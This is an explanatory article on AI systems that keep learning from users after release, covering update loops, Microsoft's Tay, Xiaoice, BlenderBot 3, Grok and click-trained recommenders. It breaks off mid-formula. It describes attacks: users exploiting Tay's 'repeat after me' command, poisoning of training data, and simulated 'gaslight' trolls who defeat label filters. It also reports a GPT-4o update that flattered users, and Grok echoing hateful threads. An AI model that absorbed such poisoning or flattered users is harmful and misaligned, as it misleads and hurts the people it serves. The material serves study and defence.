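# Deployed AI systems that learn from their users without review before release

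## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn without review?

Most AI systems stop learning before release. After a developer trains, tests and releases a model, its weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given input. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly work this way. One reason, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains, is that a model that keeps changing its weights to absorb new material often gets worse at what it could already do, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

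Other systems keep learning after release. A video app changes its rankings based on what people watched a few minutes ago. A coding assistant trains on which of its suggestions programmers accepted that morning. Engineers call this online learning. The system updates from live data while people use it, so each interaction can change how it handles the next one. Learning without review means the changed version reaches users before any person or automated test has checked it. The best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016.

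### The update loop

The process is a loop. A user acts, for example by clicking on a video or rejecting a line of code, and software records the action and derives a signal from it. In many systems this is a reward signal, a number computed from the user's reaction that training uses to determine which outputs to make more likely. An update rule then uses the signal to change something that the system keeps. The changed system handles the next request, often from a different person, and that person's reaction starts the loop again. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built this way at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its diagram runs from the user to the model server to the training worker, then back through the model server to the user.

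The same loop fits on one line:

state(t+1) = U(state(t), interaction(t))

State(t) is everything the system has kept after t interactions that can affect its later behaviour. Interaction(t) is what the next user does and what the system showed that user, and U is the update rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula for AI agents, with a state that includes the model, its memory, its tools and the order in which it works.

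A test before launch covers state(0). The system reaches state(1000) after the rule has run on a thousand interactions, none of which have happened at the time of the test. Old logs are only a partial substitute, because what users do depends on what the system shows them. For example, a recommender that starts to favour angry videos will collect clicks on angry videos. This cycle, in which a system's outputs shape the data it learns from next, is called a feedback loop. Two identical copies of a system can behave quite differently a month after release because different people used them.

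Small changes also add up. If each update preserved 99.9% of a system's tendency to refuse some dangerous request, comparing any version with the previous one would probably show no difference. After a thousand updates, though, only about 37% of the original tendency would remain (0.999 to the power of 1,000). These numbers are invented, but Shao and colleagues observed a similar kind of decline. They let two small language models train themselves on coding tasks for 200 steps and tested them on a set of harmful requests every ten steps. Safety trended downward with no attacker involved. Those models learned from tasks they had generated themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast a system would change in contact with the public.

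A developer who knows enough about U can say more. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, studied compressed language models, in which each weight is rounded to one of sixteen levels. Their method lets an update move a weight only within the gap that the rounding leaves, which limits how far the weight can move and ensures that rounding again recovers the released file exactly. Even so, they do not claim that tests of the released model carry over to the updated one, since the two compute different functions. They consider "loss of certification" the main drawback of learning after release, because benchmark reports, outside approvals and red-team reviews (in which testers attack a model to find its faults) all refer to one exact file. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions, takes a similar view: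 "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update."

*Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, grants that developers can exhaustively test a fixed system before they deploy it. But it argues that fixed systems are still no safer in practice, because the world changes around them and they either degrade or need people to step in. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from Snowflake, which sells retraining tools, cites a study in which 91% of 128 pairs of models and datasets got worse over time. Such degradation is a good reason to update systems but a much weaker reason to skip the tests, since a developer can retrain every week and still check each new version before releasing it.

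### Four places where change can be stored

The difficulty of that check depends on where the system stores what it learns. In the most fluid arrangement, the system's weights change continuously. ByteDance's Monolith, for example, keeps training after deployment on a stream of user actions as they arrive. It has two kinds of weights. Large tables hold a row of numbers for each user and each video or product, and the rows that have changed are sent to the public-facing servers about once a minute. The neural network layers that all users share change more slowly, and ByteDance updates them once a day. People are therefore using a mixture of minute-old and day-old weights, and that exact mixture may never have been tested.

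ByteDance accepts this because its models perform better when they train on fresh data. In a simulation on advertising clicks, the accuracy of the model's rankings rose from 79.66 to 79.80 (on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) when the interval between updates fell from five hours to thirty minutes. That gain is small, but in a live comparison on one of the company's advertising models, online training beat batch training by 14 to 18% on each of seven days.

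Other developers update the weights in frequent batches. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, whereas most providers of language models release a new model every few months. Batches have a major safety advantage because each run produces a finished file that the developer can test before release, though the developer may choose not to. Snowflake uses the term "continuous training" only for pipelines that include such a test. In these pipelines, a schedule or an alarm starts the run, and the new model must outperform the current one before replacing it.

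With persistent memory, an agent stores notes, records or summaries and reads them again in later sessions, while the model's weights stay the same. (An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files or browsing the web.) Each session of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins fresh but loads notes that the agent wrote earlier from its user's corrections, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that combines material from many past chats, without any request to remember it, into a summary that the user can read and correct.

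Memory can hold more than facts about a user. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) also counts lists of unfinished tasks, permissions and stored login credentials as memory, since any of these can affect or authorise a later action. Most such records belong to one person or one project, so the "next user" in the loop is often the same person a day later, and a bad note usually does less widespread damage than a bad change to the weights. Agents that share a memory don't have this protection. Researchers have so far given little attention to checking what enters memory. Of the 435 works the paper reviews, 269 deal with retrieving stored records, 87 with validating them and 27 with any form of rollback. These are counts of research papers, so they are only a rough guide to commercial products.

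Finally, a system can change its behaviour without storing anything. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced a series of antisemitic posts. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed a code update that was active for 16 hours and left the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update had brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret those posts.

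According to xAI, the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The posts entered through the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. In the notation above, the part of the state that kept changing was outside the model, in what people had written on X. A test of the weights alone would have given the same result before and during the incident. The repair was simple because xAI could remove the code and had no corrupted weights to fix.

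### What an ordinary release puts in the way

Conventional software also changes constantly, and its engineers limit the harm from changes mainly through a release gate, a point at which a changed version must pass tests or approval before it serves users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook on running large services, describes the usual sequence. Engineers build a candidate version, leaving the live version unchanged, and run automated tests on the candidate. If it passes, they release it to a small share of users, the "canary", while everyone else stays on the old version for comparison. If the candidate does noticeably worse, the engineers return the canary users to a configuration they already know to be good.

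Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first limits the errors it can cause. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of everyone reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1% and gives engineers the same information about the fault.

Google's guidance assumes that some defects will get past the tests, since no test environment matches real use exactly. Staged rollout is meant to catch those defects, but it takes time. A team that releases once a week can watch a canary for days, while one that releases twenty times a day has to judge each version much faster. A harm that takes a week to become visible will not show up in an hour. The same limit applies to any model updated every two hours, however good its automated tests are.

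It is also harder to know what counts as an error with language models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates before release that spring. Each candidate went through automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, then hands-on testing by experienced staff, then safety evaluations that could block a launch. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, in which users are randomly given the old or the new version, before people at the company made the final decision. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed this review but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

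The comparison with the live version belongs in that sequence because more training on real data does not reliably produce a better system. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested this for software that plans a car's route through traffic. The study treated a planner as the deployed version and updated it on logs of real driving, one type of traffic situation at a time. It then ran the results in closed loop, meaning that the planner's own decisions determined what happened next. None of the main update methods measurably improved on the original planner. In a set of tests more than ten times larger, every final version evaluated did worse. A gate that checked only whether training had gone smoothly might have let those versions through.

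Review before release is hard to apply to weights that change continuously, because there is no fixed version to test. A developer can get around that by copying the weights at intervals, testing each copy and serving only those that pass, while training continues elsewhere. The model that users get is then less up to date, although keeping it up to date was the reason for learning continuously.

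### Drift, poisoning and rollback

Three terms describe what can go wrong and how a developer might recover. A restaurant kitchen with a shared recipe card can illustrate them.

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose and that needs no attacker. The cooks notice that diners finish their soup when it is a little saltier, so each week one of them raises the amount on the card by a pinch. After a year the soup is unpleasant, though every single change looked like an improvement. (Engineers also speak of "data drift", as Snowflake does, when the incoming data changes and the model does not. That is closer to the diners' tastes changing while the card stays the same.)

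Poisoning means deliberately feeding a learning system inputs that change its later behaviour. It is like a resentful former employee slipping into a kitchen and changing "teaspoon" to "tablespoon" on a recipe card. The cooks who follow the card the next day believe they are doing nothing wrong, and the person responsible has already left.

A rollback point is a saved version, known to be sound, to which the system can be returned. In the kitchen it is a photocopy of the card from the week when everyone liked the soup. A snapshot is any saved copy of a system's weights or memory, whether or not it is sound. Monolith takes one every day to recover from machine failures, but if poisoning began last week, yesterday's snapshot contains it. Memory is harder to roll back because the same information may be stored in several places. OpenAI warns on a help page that deleting a chat does not necessarily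 delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

The table below compares the main cases by what changes, how often, and what checks, if any, a change must pass before release. Some cases had such checks, so they are not examples of unreviewed learning, but they are included as comparisons to help judge how much the checks achieve. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor's Composer, a model that writes and edits code, has to pass automated tests before each release. The GPT-4o update had both automated tests and human approval.

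| System | What changes | How often | Gate before the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Behaviour picked up from Twitter users | During live conversation | None known for changes after launch |
| Click-trained recommenders, such as Monolith | Weights | About every minute for user and item tables, daily for shared layers | None described; changes take effect on arrival |
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None described in Jain's account |
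| Cursor Composer | Weights | As often as every five hours | Automated tests for significant regressions |
| Memory-writing agents | Notes and summaries, with weights fixed | During or between sessions | Often none, though some products let users review the memory later |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Weights, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Five major updates in about a year | Automated evaluations, expert testing, an A/B test and human approval |

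## What happened to Microsoft's Tay, and what did it learn?

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation. The chatbot wrote in the voice of a 19-year-old American woman and was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its developers built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

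Microsoft told the public that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its language to each person, as Fortune (2016) reported on launch day. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, mentions a "simple profile" of each user that included a nickname, favourite food and relationship status.

Microsoft tested Tay before releasing it to the public. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built filters, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested the bot under a range of conditions. He gave no figures for any of this.

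### Sixteen hours on Twitter

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together what happened next from tweets and threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, 4chan users provoked the bot more or less at random, with some funny results but no sign that they understood how it worked. At about 16:50, somebody noticed that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions were on 4chan five minutes later.

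Microsoft began deleting the worst posts, but there were too many, and the company took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025). By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is roughly 100 a minute, and nobody approved them first. Another article in the AI Incident Database contrasts this with M, an assistant Facebook had released the previous August, in which people made the final decision on what the system said.

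Microsoft's explanation changed over the following two days. It first blamed the learning, in a statement quoted by The Verge: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A second statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, described a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Lee's post then described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and a "critical oversight" in preparing for it. Learning racism from users is a problem with online learning, but posting any text on command is an ordinary software flaw, which a bot would have even if it never learned anything. Microsoft never published a technical account showing how much each fault contributed.

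Tay came back by accident a week later. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that on 30 March it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times per second to more than 200,000 followers. Tay was tweeting at its own account and instantly answering itself, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016). The account went private within minutes. The Independent's *TayTweets* quotes a statement from Microsoft that it had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing. So the second failure came from poor control over which version was connected to the public, not from trolls. Microsoft's later chatbot Zo avoided contentious topics altogether, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

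### Copied, retrieved or learned?

Most accounts describe Tay as a system that its users poisoned. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users skewed Tay's dataset towards racist language by exploiting a feedback loop. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, still puts Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning.

That account can only be right if words that one user fed to Tay changed what it later wrote to somebody else. Many of the notorious tweets are not evidence of this, because users produced them with the command "repeat after me". The command worked as soon as anyone found it, and the text appeared once, in reply to the person who had asked for it.

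The blog Exploring Possibility Space at first claimed that the repeated phrases also entered Tay's language system and came up again in later conversations. It withdrew the claim within hours, after its author searched for examples and found no case of Tay reusing the phrases. The blog guesses that "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule left over from development, but its author had no access to the code.

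Other posts copied users less directly. Ethics Unwrapped describes a troll who suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the accusation as fact. Tay may have learned the claim, or it may have built its reply from the message it had just received, which requires no memory beyond the current exchange.

The replies most likely to show that Tay learned from its users are offensive answers to harmless questions. In the most famous example, from an otherwise ordinary chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". One article in the AI Incident Database cites this reply as proof that Tay had internalised what the trolls taught it. Exploring Possibility Space agrees that nobody had asked Tay to repeat the sentence, but treats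 it as a typical error by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text and joins the wrong pieces. On that reading, Tay could have written it just after launch, before learning anything from users.

*TayAndYou*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Smerity, goes further and argues that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". Smerity compared some of Tay's most admired and most hated replies with older tweets and found that many were nearly exact copies. One apparently witty answer duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. If the training data already contained the offensive replies, users only had to find the questions that brought them out, and Smerity thinks it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning. However, the evidence is a handful of examples and can't explain every tweet. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space,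 who claimed to have worked on Tay, also described the bot as essentially a search engine, but nobody has confirmed that.

Tay's posts were also inconsistent, which fits badly with a steady slide into extremism. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now". It praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero in one reply and insulted her in another, and The Verge found that Tay had not been told to repeat either phrase. A bot that picks up fragments from many people would behave like this whether it picked them up before or after launch.

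Tay posted so often that it could have produced many offensive tweets without changing over the day. If one in a thousand of its 96,000 tweets had been offensive from the start, there would have been 96 of them, more than enough to supply the newspaper coverage. The surviving tweets are also a very unrepresentative sample, because trolls chose which ones to photograph and share, and Microsoft deleted others.

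Two kinds of evidence would be much more convincing. One is a phrase absent from the training data that Tay used unprompted with a stranger after another user had taught it. The other is a rising share of offensive answers to a set of ordinary questions asked every hour from new accounts. Microsoft may have the records to check for both, but it has not released them.

Online learning can still be vulnerable to trolls. Exploring Possibility Space reproduces a developer's account of a much smaller chatbot that became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer used the logs to trace the bot's hostility towards Asian people to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later, after many other conversations, the bot was less racist but still produced an occasional slur. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but the developer had a log connecting one user's messages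 to the bot's later output, which the public record on Tay lacks.

### Why did Xiaoice not go the same way?

Microsoft already had a chatbot of this kind in China. Fortune reported that Xiaoice launched in May 2014 and had talked with 15 million people through the social network Weibo by the time Tay appeared. Some journalists called Xiaoice the "nicer" or "kinder" bot, according to a Santa Clara University comparison of the two.

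Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice reused its conversations with users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) explains that Microsoft stored these conversations as pairs of messages and replies. When a new message came in, the software searched a database of these pairs and others collected from the internet for up to 400 possible replies, then ranked them. By May 2018, Microsoft had stored more than 30 billion pairs from Xiaoice's conversations, and 70% of its replies came from those conversations. A neural network trained on the same pairs supplied answers on topics that the database covered poorly.

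A system like this can learn while its weights stay fixed, because adding a pair to the database is enough to change a later reply. If Tay worked in a similar way, both sides of the argument about it could be partly right. Most of its replies would have been old text, but new text could also have been added to the database during the day, though it is unknown whether any was.

Xiaoice's main protection was a filter that screened conversations before the bot reused them. Software labelled each pair of message and reply by topic, sentiment and similar features, and kept only the pairs whose replies suited the character Microsoft had written for the bot, an 18-year-old who is always sympathetic and reliable. It also removed personal information and inappropriate content. Microsoft ran A/B tests on new components too, but it usually measured the length of conversations and the number of active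 users. Those measures would show whether people enjoyed a change, but might not reveal that it had made the bot offensive, because people can enjoy talking to an offensive bot.

The two bots differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether Xiaoice fared better because of good engineering, such as its filter, or because of an easier environment. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) points out that Xiaoice learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down a campaign like 4chan's. The bots also had different users, languages and training data, and the published design describes Xiaoice two years after Tay's failure. Xiaoice does show that a chatbot can reuse its users' conversations on an enormous scale for years without failing as Tay did.

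### BlenderBot 3 and the problem of trolls

Meta took a more cautious approach in August 2022, when it put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public web page for adults in the United States. Meta wanted the bot to learn from the public, and the paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The paper describes the bot as learning continually, but a footnote to the title adds that "the model is not updated online". Meta would instead collect conversations, retrain in large batches and release each new version with an evaluation against earlier ones. A troll could therefore spoil the data for a future version but could not change the model that the next visitor talked to.

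Users could mark any message with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the page asked whether the message was, for example, off topic, incorrect or rude, and the bot sometimes asked what it should have said. A separate safety classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either as unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Users could opt out of sharing their conversations by unticking a box.

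Feedback of this sort can improve a chatbot. In a controlled study with paid workers, Meta's researchers tried several ways of learning from it on the previous model, BlenderBot 2. Human judges rated 33.2% of the original model's replies as good, compared with 47.0% after training on thumbs up and down together with corrections to individual steps, such as a badly chosen search query. However, paid workers have little reason to sabotage a chatbot, unlike some members of the public.

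In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a benchmark called SafetyMix to study how much damage saboteurs can cause. They drew messages from a pool of 30,000 that earlier workers had labelled as safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. "Helpers" gave correct labels, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They then trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its errors on 1,000 clean ones, counting safe and unsafe messages equally, so that guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

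The error rate rose from 4% when all the users were helpers to 31% when half were trolls. The team then tried to filter out bad labels before training. The basic method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. A disagreement suggests a bad label. The software can then remove individual messages, every message from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, or both.

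| Filter applied before training | Helpers only | Half trolls who flip labels | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data (for comparison) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining both kinds of removal worked best against ordinary trolls because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. A single odd label might be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten are unlikely to be. A softer version of the method gives each message a trust score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the user's label is correct. If the model gives a message a 90% chance of being unsafe and the user labels it safe, the score is 0.1. The method then combines this score with the average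 score of the user's other messages. This version reduced the error rate to 15%.

The filters were imprecise. The best one caught 83% of the mislabelled messages from ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the messages it threw away were actually mislabelled.

The last column, for gaslight trolls, is more worrying. These users send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and always mark them as safe. None of the filters improved on ordinary training against them, and the three in the table made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the filter to compare them to. This case is also the closest to Tay. People who feed a chatbot hateful remarks as if they were normal conversation don't label them as hateful, and a bot that imitates whatever users send it treats all of it as acceptable.

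In a sample from BlenderBot 3's public deployment, paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. The researchers also had workers label 527 messages from 81 conversations, and again found that judging a message together with the user's other messages identified trolls better than judging it alone. Meta planned to use such filters on the data for later versions.

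The SafetyMix numbers are best read with some caution because the trolls were simulated, the training sets were tiny, and the system being trained was a small classifier, not a chatbot. Ju and colleagues also tested only one round of learning. They left open whether errors would accumulate or correct themselves over many rounds, which is the most important question for a system that never stops learning. A later section covers how few hostile users it takes to corrupt a larger system.

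### Grok, and how a bot can seem to learn

In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts much like Tay's, some praising Hitler. xAI traced them to a code update that changed the bot's instructions. The company's statement shows how a bot can produce such posts without any learning in its weights.

The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and began running ablations, removing parts of the system to find which one caused them. They narrowed the cause to a few lines of instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One line encouraged Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. A third read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

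For a friendly thread about football, these are harmless instructions. In a thread full of hate speech they told the model to match it. xAI found that Grok gave priority to fitting in with earlier posts over refusing, and that it reinforced "any previously user-triggered leanings" in the same thread. The process can be written as two steps:

reply(t) = f(weights, instructions, thread(t))

thread(t+1) = thread(t) + reply(t) + the next user's post

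Here f is the fixed calculation the model uses to turn text into a reply. The weights are the same at every step, but the thread grows, and Grok's own replies become part of what it reads next. If a user posts something extreme and Grok answers in kind, its next reply starts from two extreme posts instead of one, which creates a feedback loop within that conversation. Because the faulty instructions applied to all of X at once, many threads could go wrong independently on the same day, and from outside it would look as though Grok itself had changed its views.

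xAI's public explanations changed much as Microsoft's had. On 8 July, in a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI said that feedback from X's users allowed it to "update the model where training could be improved". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI did not blame Grok's instructions until its apology at the end of the week. All of this is the company's own account, but xAI published Grok's new instructions, so outsiders can at least read those.

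Asking the same question in an empty thread is a fairly simple way to tell the two mechanisms apart. If hateful content in the original thread caused the bad answer, the bot should now answer normally, provided it isn't pulling in posts from elsewhere. If the bot has learned the hatred, in its weights or in a database of past replies, it will give the bad answer in new conversations too, even with people who have never seen the old ones. xAI could also delete the instructions line by line, because it had access to the whole system. Outsiders studying Tay had to work from screenshots, cached pages and the tweets that Microsoft had not yet deleted.

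## Why do recommenders that learn from clicks drift, and how far?

Recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, songs or posts people see next, clearly learn from their users, whereas nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay did. Developers of recommenders publish detailed accounts of how clicks change the weights and how many minutes each change takes to reach the public. The long-term effects of this learning are much less clear.

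Critics of recommenders often merge three claims: that the model's rankings drift, that the mix of content people see narrows, and that users' own tastes or opinions change. Any of these can be true without the others. A model can drift towards longer videos while covering as many subjects as before, and someone can watch only football for a month without changing how they vote.

### How a click reaches the weights

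ByteDance built Monolith to learn continuously because people's interests change quickly, which Liu and colleagues call concept drift. In the logs, concept drift is hard to distinguish from drift in the recommender itself. If a user watches more cooking videos this month than last, either the user has taken up cooking or the recommender has been offering more of it.

The software keeps two running queues, one for what people did and one for the details of each recommendation. A program called a joiner matches the two, using a key unique to each request. A person may see a product today and buy it days later, so the joiner moves older records to disk in case a matching action arrives late. Each match becomes a training example that records whether a person clicked on an item they were shown. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and adjust the model's weights.

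Most recommendations get no click, so Monolith discards many of the unclicked examples before training. This alone would make the model predict far too many clicks, so the software corrects for it when making predictions. ByteDance can make this correction because it knows exactly how many examples it discarded. It can't correct in the same way for how often the recommender showed each video, because it doesn't know how many clicks a video would have received if shown more often.

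Monolith sends only the table rows that have changed, because the full model takes up several terabytes, too much to resend every minute. In the paper's example, 100,000 changed rows come to about 400 megabytes a minute. Monolith updates the shared layers once a day, when traffic is lowest.

ByteDance found that daily snapshots were enough, although it had expected such frequent updates to require more frequent ones. If 1,000 machines hold the model and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. If 15 million people use the service daily, that failure erases one day of learning about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues report that a model from the previous day works "embarrassingly well" in these conditions, so they accepted the loss to save computation.

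This calculation covers only lost updates. It doesn't cover the case where every machine works properly but all of them have learned something harmful, because restoring yesterday's snapshot would then erase a day of learning about every user.

The evidence for updating every minute is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the advertising simulation, nearly all the small gain came from cutting the update interval from five hours to one hour, and cutting it to thirty minutes added only 0.02 points. ByteDance's live test compared online training with batch training, so it doesn't show how much better updating every minute is than updating hourly.

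Other companies have nevertheless done the same. *CS3* (2026) calls the practice widely adopted in the industry and describes another deployed recommender, whose loop often takes about thirty minutes. Network speed constrains the largest systems. According to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), copying a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes more than four hours.

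Meta has sped up one part of the process much further. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run on Instagram Reels since late 2025. It stores a row of numbers for each video and sends changed rows to the public-facing servers every 15 seconds, so a change arrives in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes. In the older system, an hourly snapshot overwrote fresh rows with staler ones, which caused a visible, regular dip in how recent the recommended videos were.

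The Russian streaming service Yandex Music updates a whole model at once. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 45 minutes between a listener's action and an updated model that reflects it. The trainer uploads new weights every ten minutes and the serving machines fetch them on the same schedule, or about a thousand versions a week. Yandex removes data from listeners who were using test models, because that data would create a feedback loop with the training data. It keeps the loop between the main model and its own listeners, because the system learns through it.

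These systems differ in whether any part stays fixed while the rest keeps learning. Part of Yandex's model learns to copy the scores of a larger "teacher" model, whose weights do not change during that training. The teacher learned from a year of listening logs, which past recommendations influenced, but it can't change from hour to hour in response to the smaller model. By contrast, *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, in which the recommender and the model that scores its suggestions both train on the same live stream. The scoring model estimates engagement and commercial value. If users' reactions change both models in the same direction, a good score is weak evidence that the recommender still behaves as it did at launch.

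### Two videos with the same appeal

Learning from clicks can go wrong even without bad data or an attacker. Suppose a system has two videos, A and B, and each has a 10% chance of being clicked when shown. The system shows each video 20 times. A gets 3 clicks and B gets 1, so A's apparent click rate is 15% and B's is 5%. With 20 showings each, two equally appealing videos like these will differ by at least two clicks about 42% of the time by chance.

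A system that always shows whichever option looks best now shows A. Over the next thousand showings, A's apparent rate falls towards its true value of 10%, which is still well above 5%. B's apparent rate stays at 5% because the system has stopped collecting data on it. The system will show B again only if A's apparent rate drops below 5%, and the chance of that ever happening is about 3%. The system will therefore probably never correct its underestimate of B.

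Viewers lose nothing in this example because the videos are equally good. But the same thing can happen to a better video. Even if 15% of viewers would click on B, there is about an 18% chance that it would get no more than one click in its first 20 showings. The logs would then seem to support the system's choice, with thousands of showings for A at a steady 10% and a poor record for B. (A few fake clicks at the start could also tip the balance, as a later section discusses.)

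The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item that doesn't look best to learn more about it. The simplest method is to choose at random a small share of the time. If that share is 5%, B will get about 25 of the next 1,000 showings, enough for the system to begin correcting its estimate of B.

Better methods concentrate on items about which the system knows little. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tested two of them on simulated users. The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus to each item's click rate:

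score = clicks / showings + √(2 ln f(t) / showings), where f(t) = 1 + t (ln t)²

In this formula, t is the total number of showings so far, and "showings" under the square root is the number for that item alone. After 40 showings in total, the bonus is 0.79 for both videos, so A leads by 0.94 to 0.84. A's bonus shrinks every time the system shows it. If A gets no clicks in its next five showings, its score falls to 0.84 while B's rises to 0.86, so the system shows B next.

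Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each item, the system draws a random click rate from the range its record makes plausible, then shows the item with the highest draw. With 3 clicks for A and 1 for B, the system would show B about 17% of the time. If viewers then click on B, its draws tend to be higher and the system shows it more often.

Instagram had a related problem, in that new videos could miss out on viewers before they had any record. The older system gave a fixed low score to any video without a stored row, and only 10 to 20% of videos less than 15 minutes old had one. Na and colleagues found that views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled after Meta changed the system to give every video a proper score. Faster updating was one of several changes behind that result, so it can help new material and doesn't always favour what is already popular.

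### When does retraining settle down?

Exploration corrects a system's mistakes about users whose behaviour stays the same, but it helps less when the recommendations change what users do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

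Standard machine learning assumes that training data come from one fixed source. In this theory the data depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's weights, D(θ) is the pattern of behaviour that people show when a system with those weights makes the decisions. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

θ(t+1) = the weights with the lowest average error on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if this rule gives back the same model. Retraining reaches a stable model if ε < γ/β and the way the system measures error meets some technical conditions. Here ε is the sensitivity of behaviour, or how far the data can move when the weights move by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values, so a higher γ means that the data determine the best weights more precisely. The number β limits how abruptly the direction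 of training can change when the weights or data change a little.

Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing.

A one-line case makes this easier to see:

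θ(t+1) = a + eθ(t)

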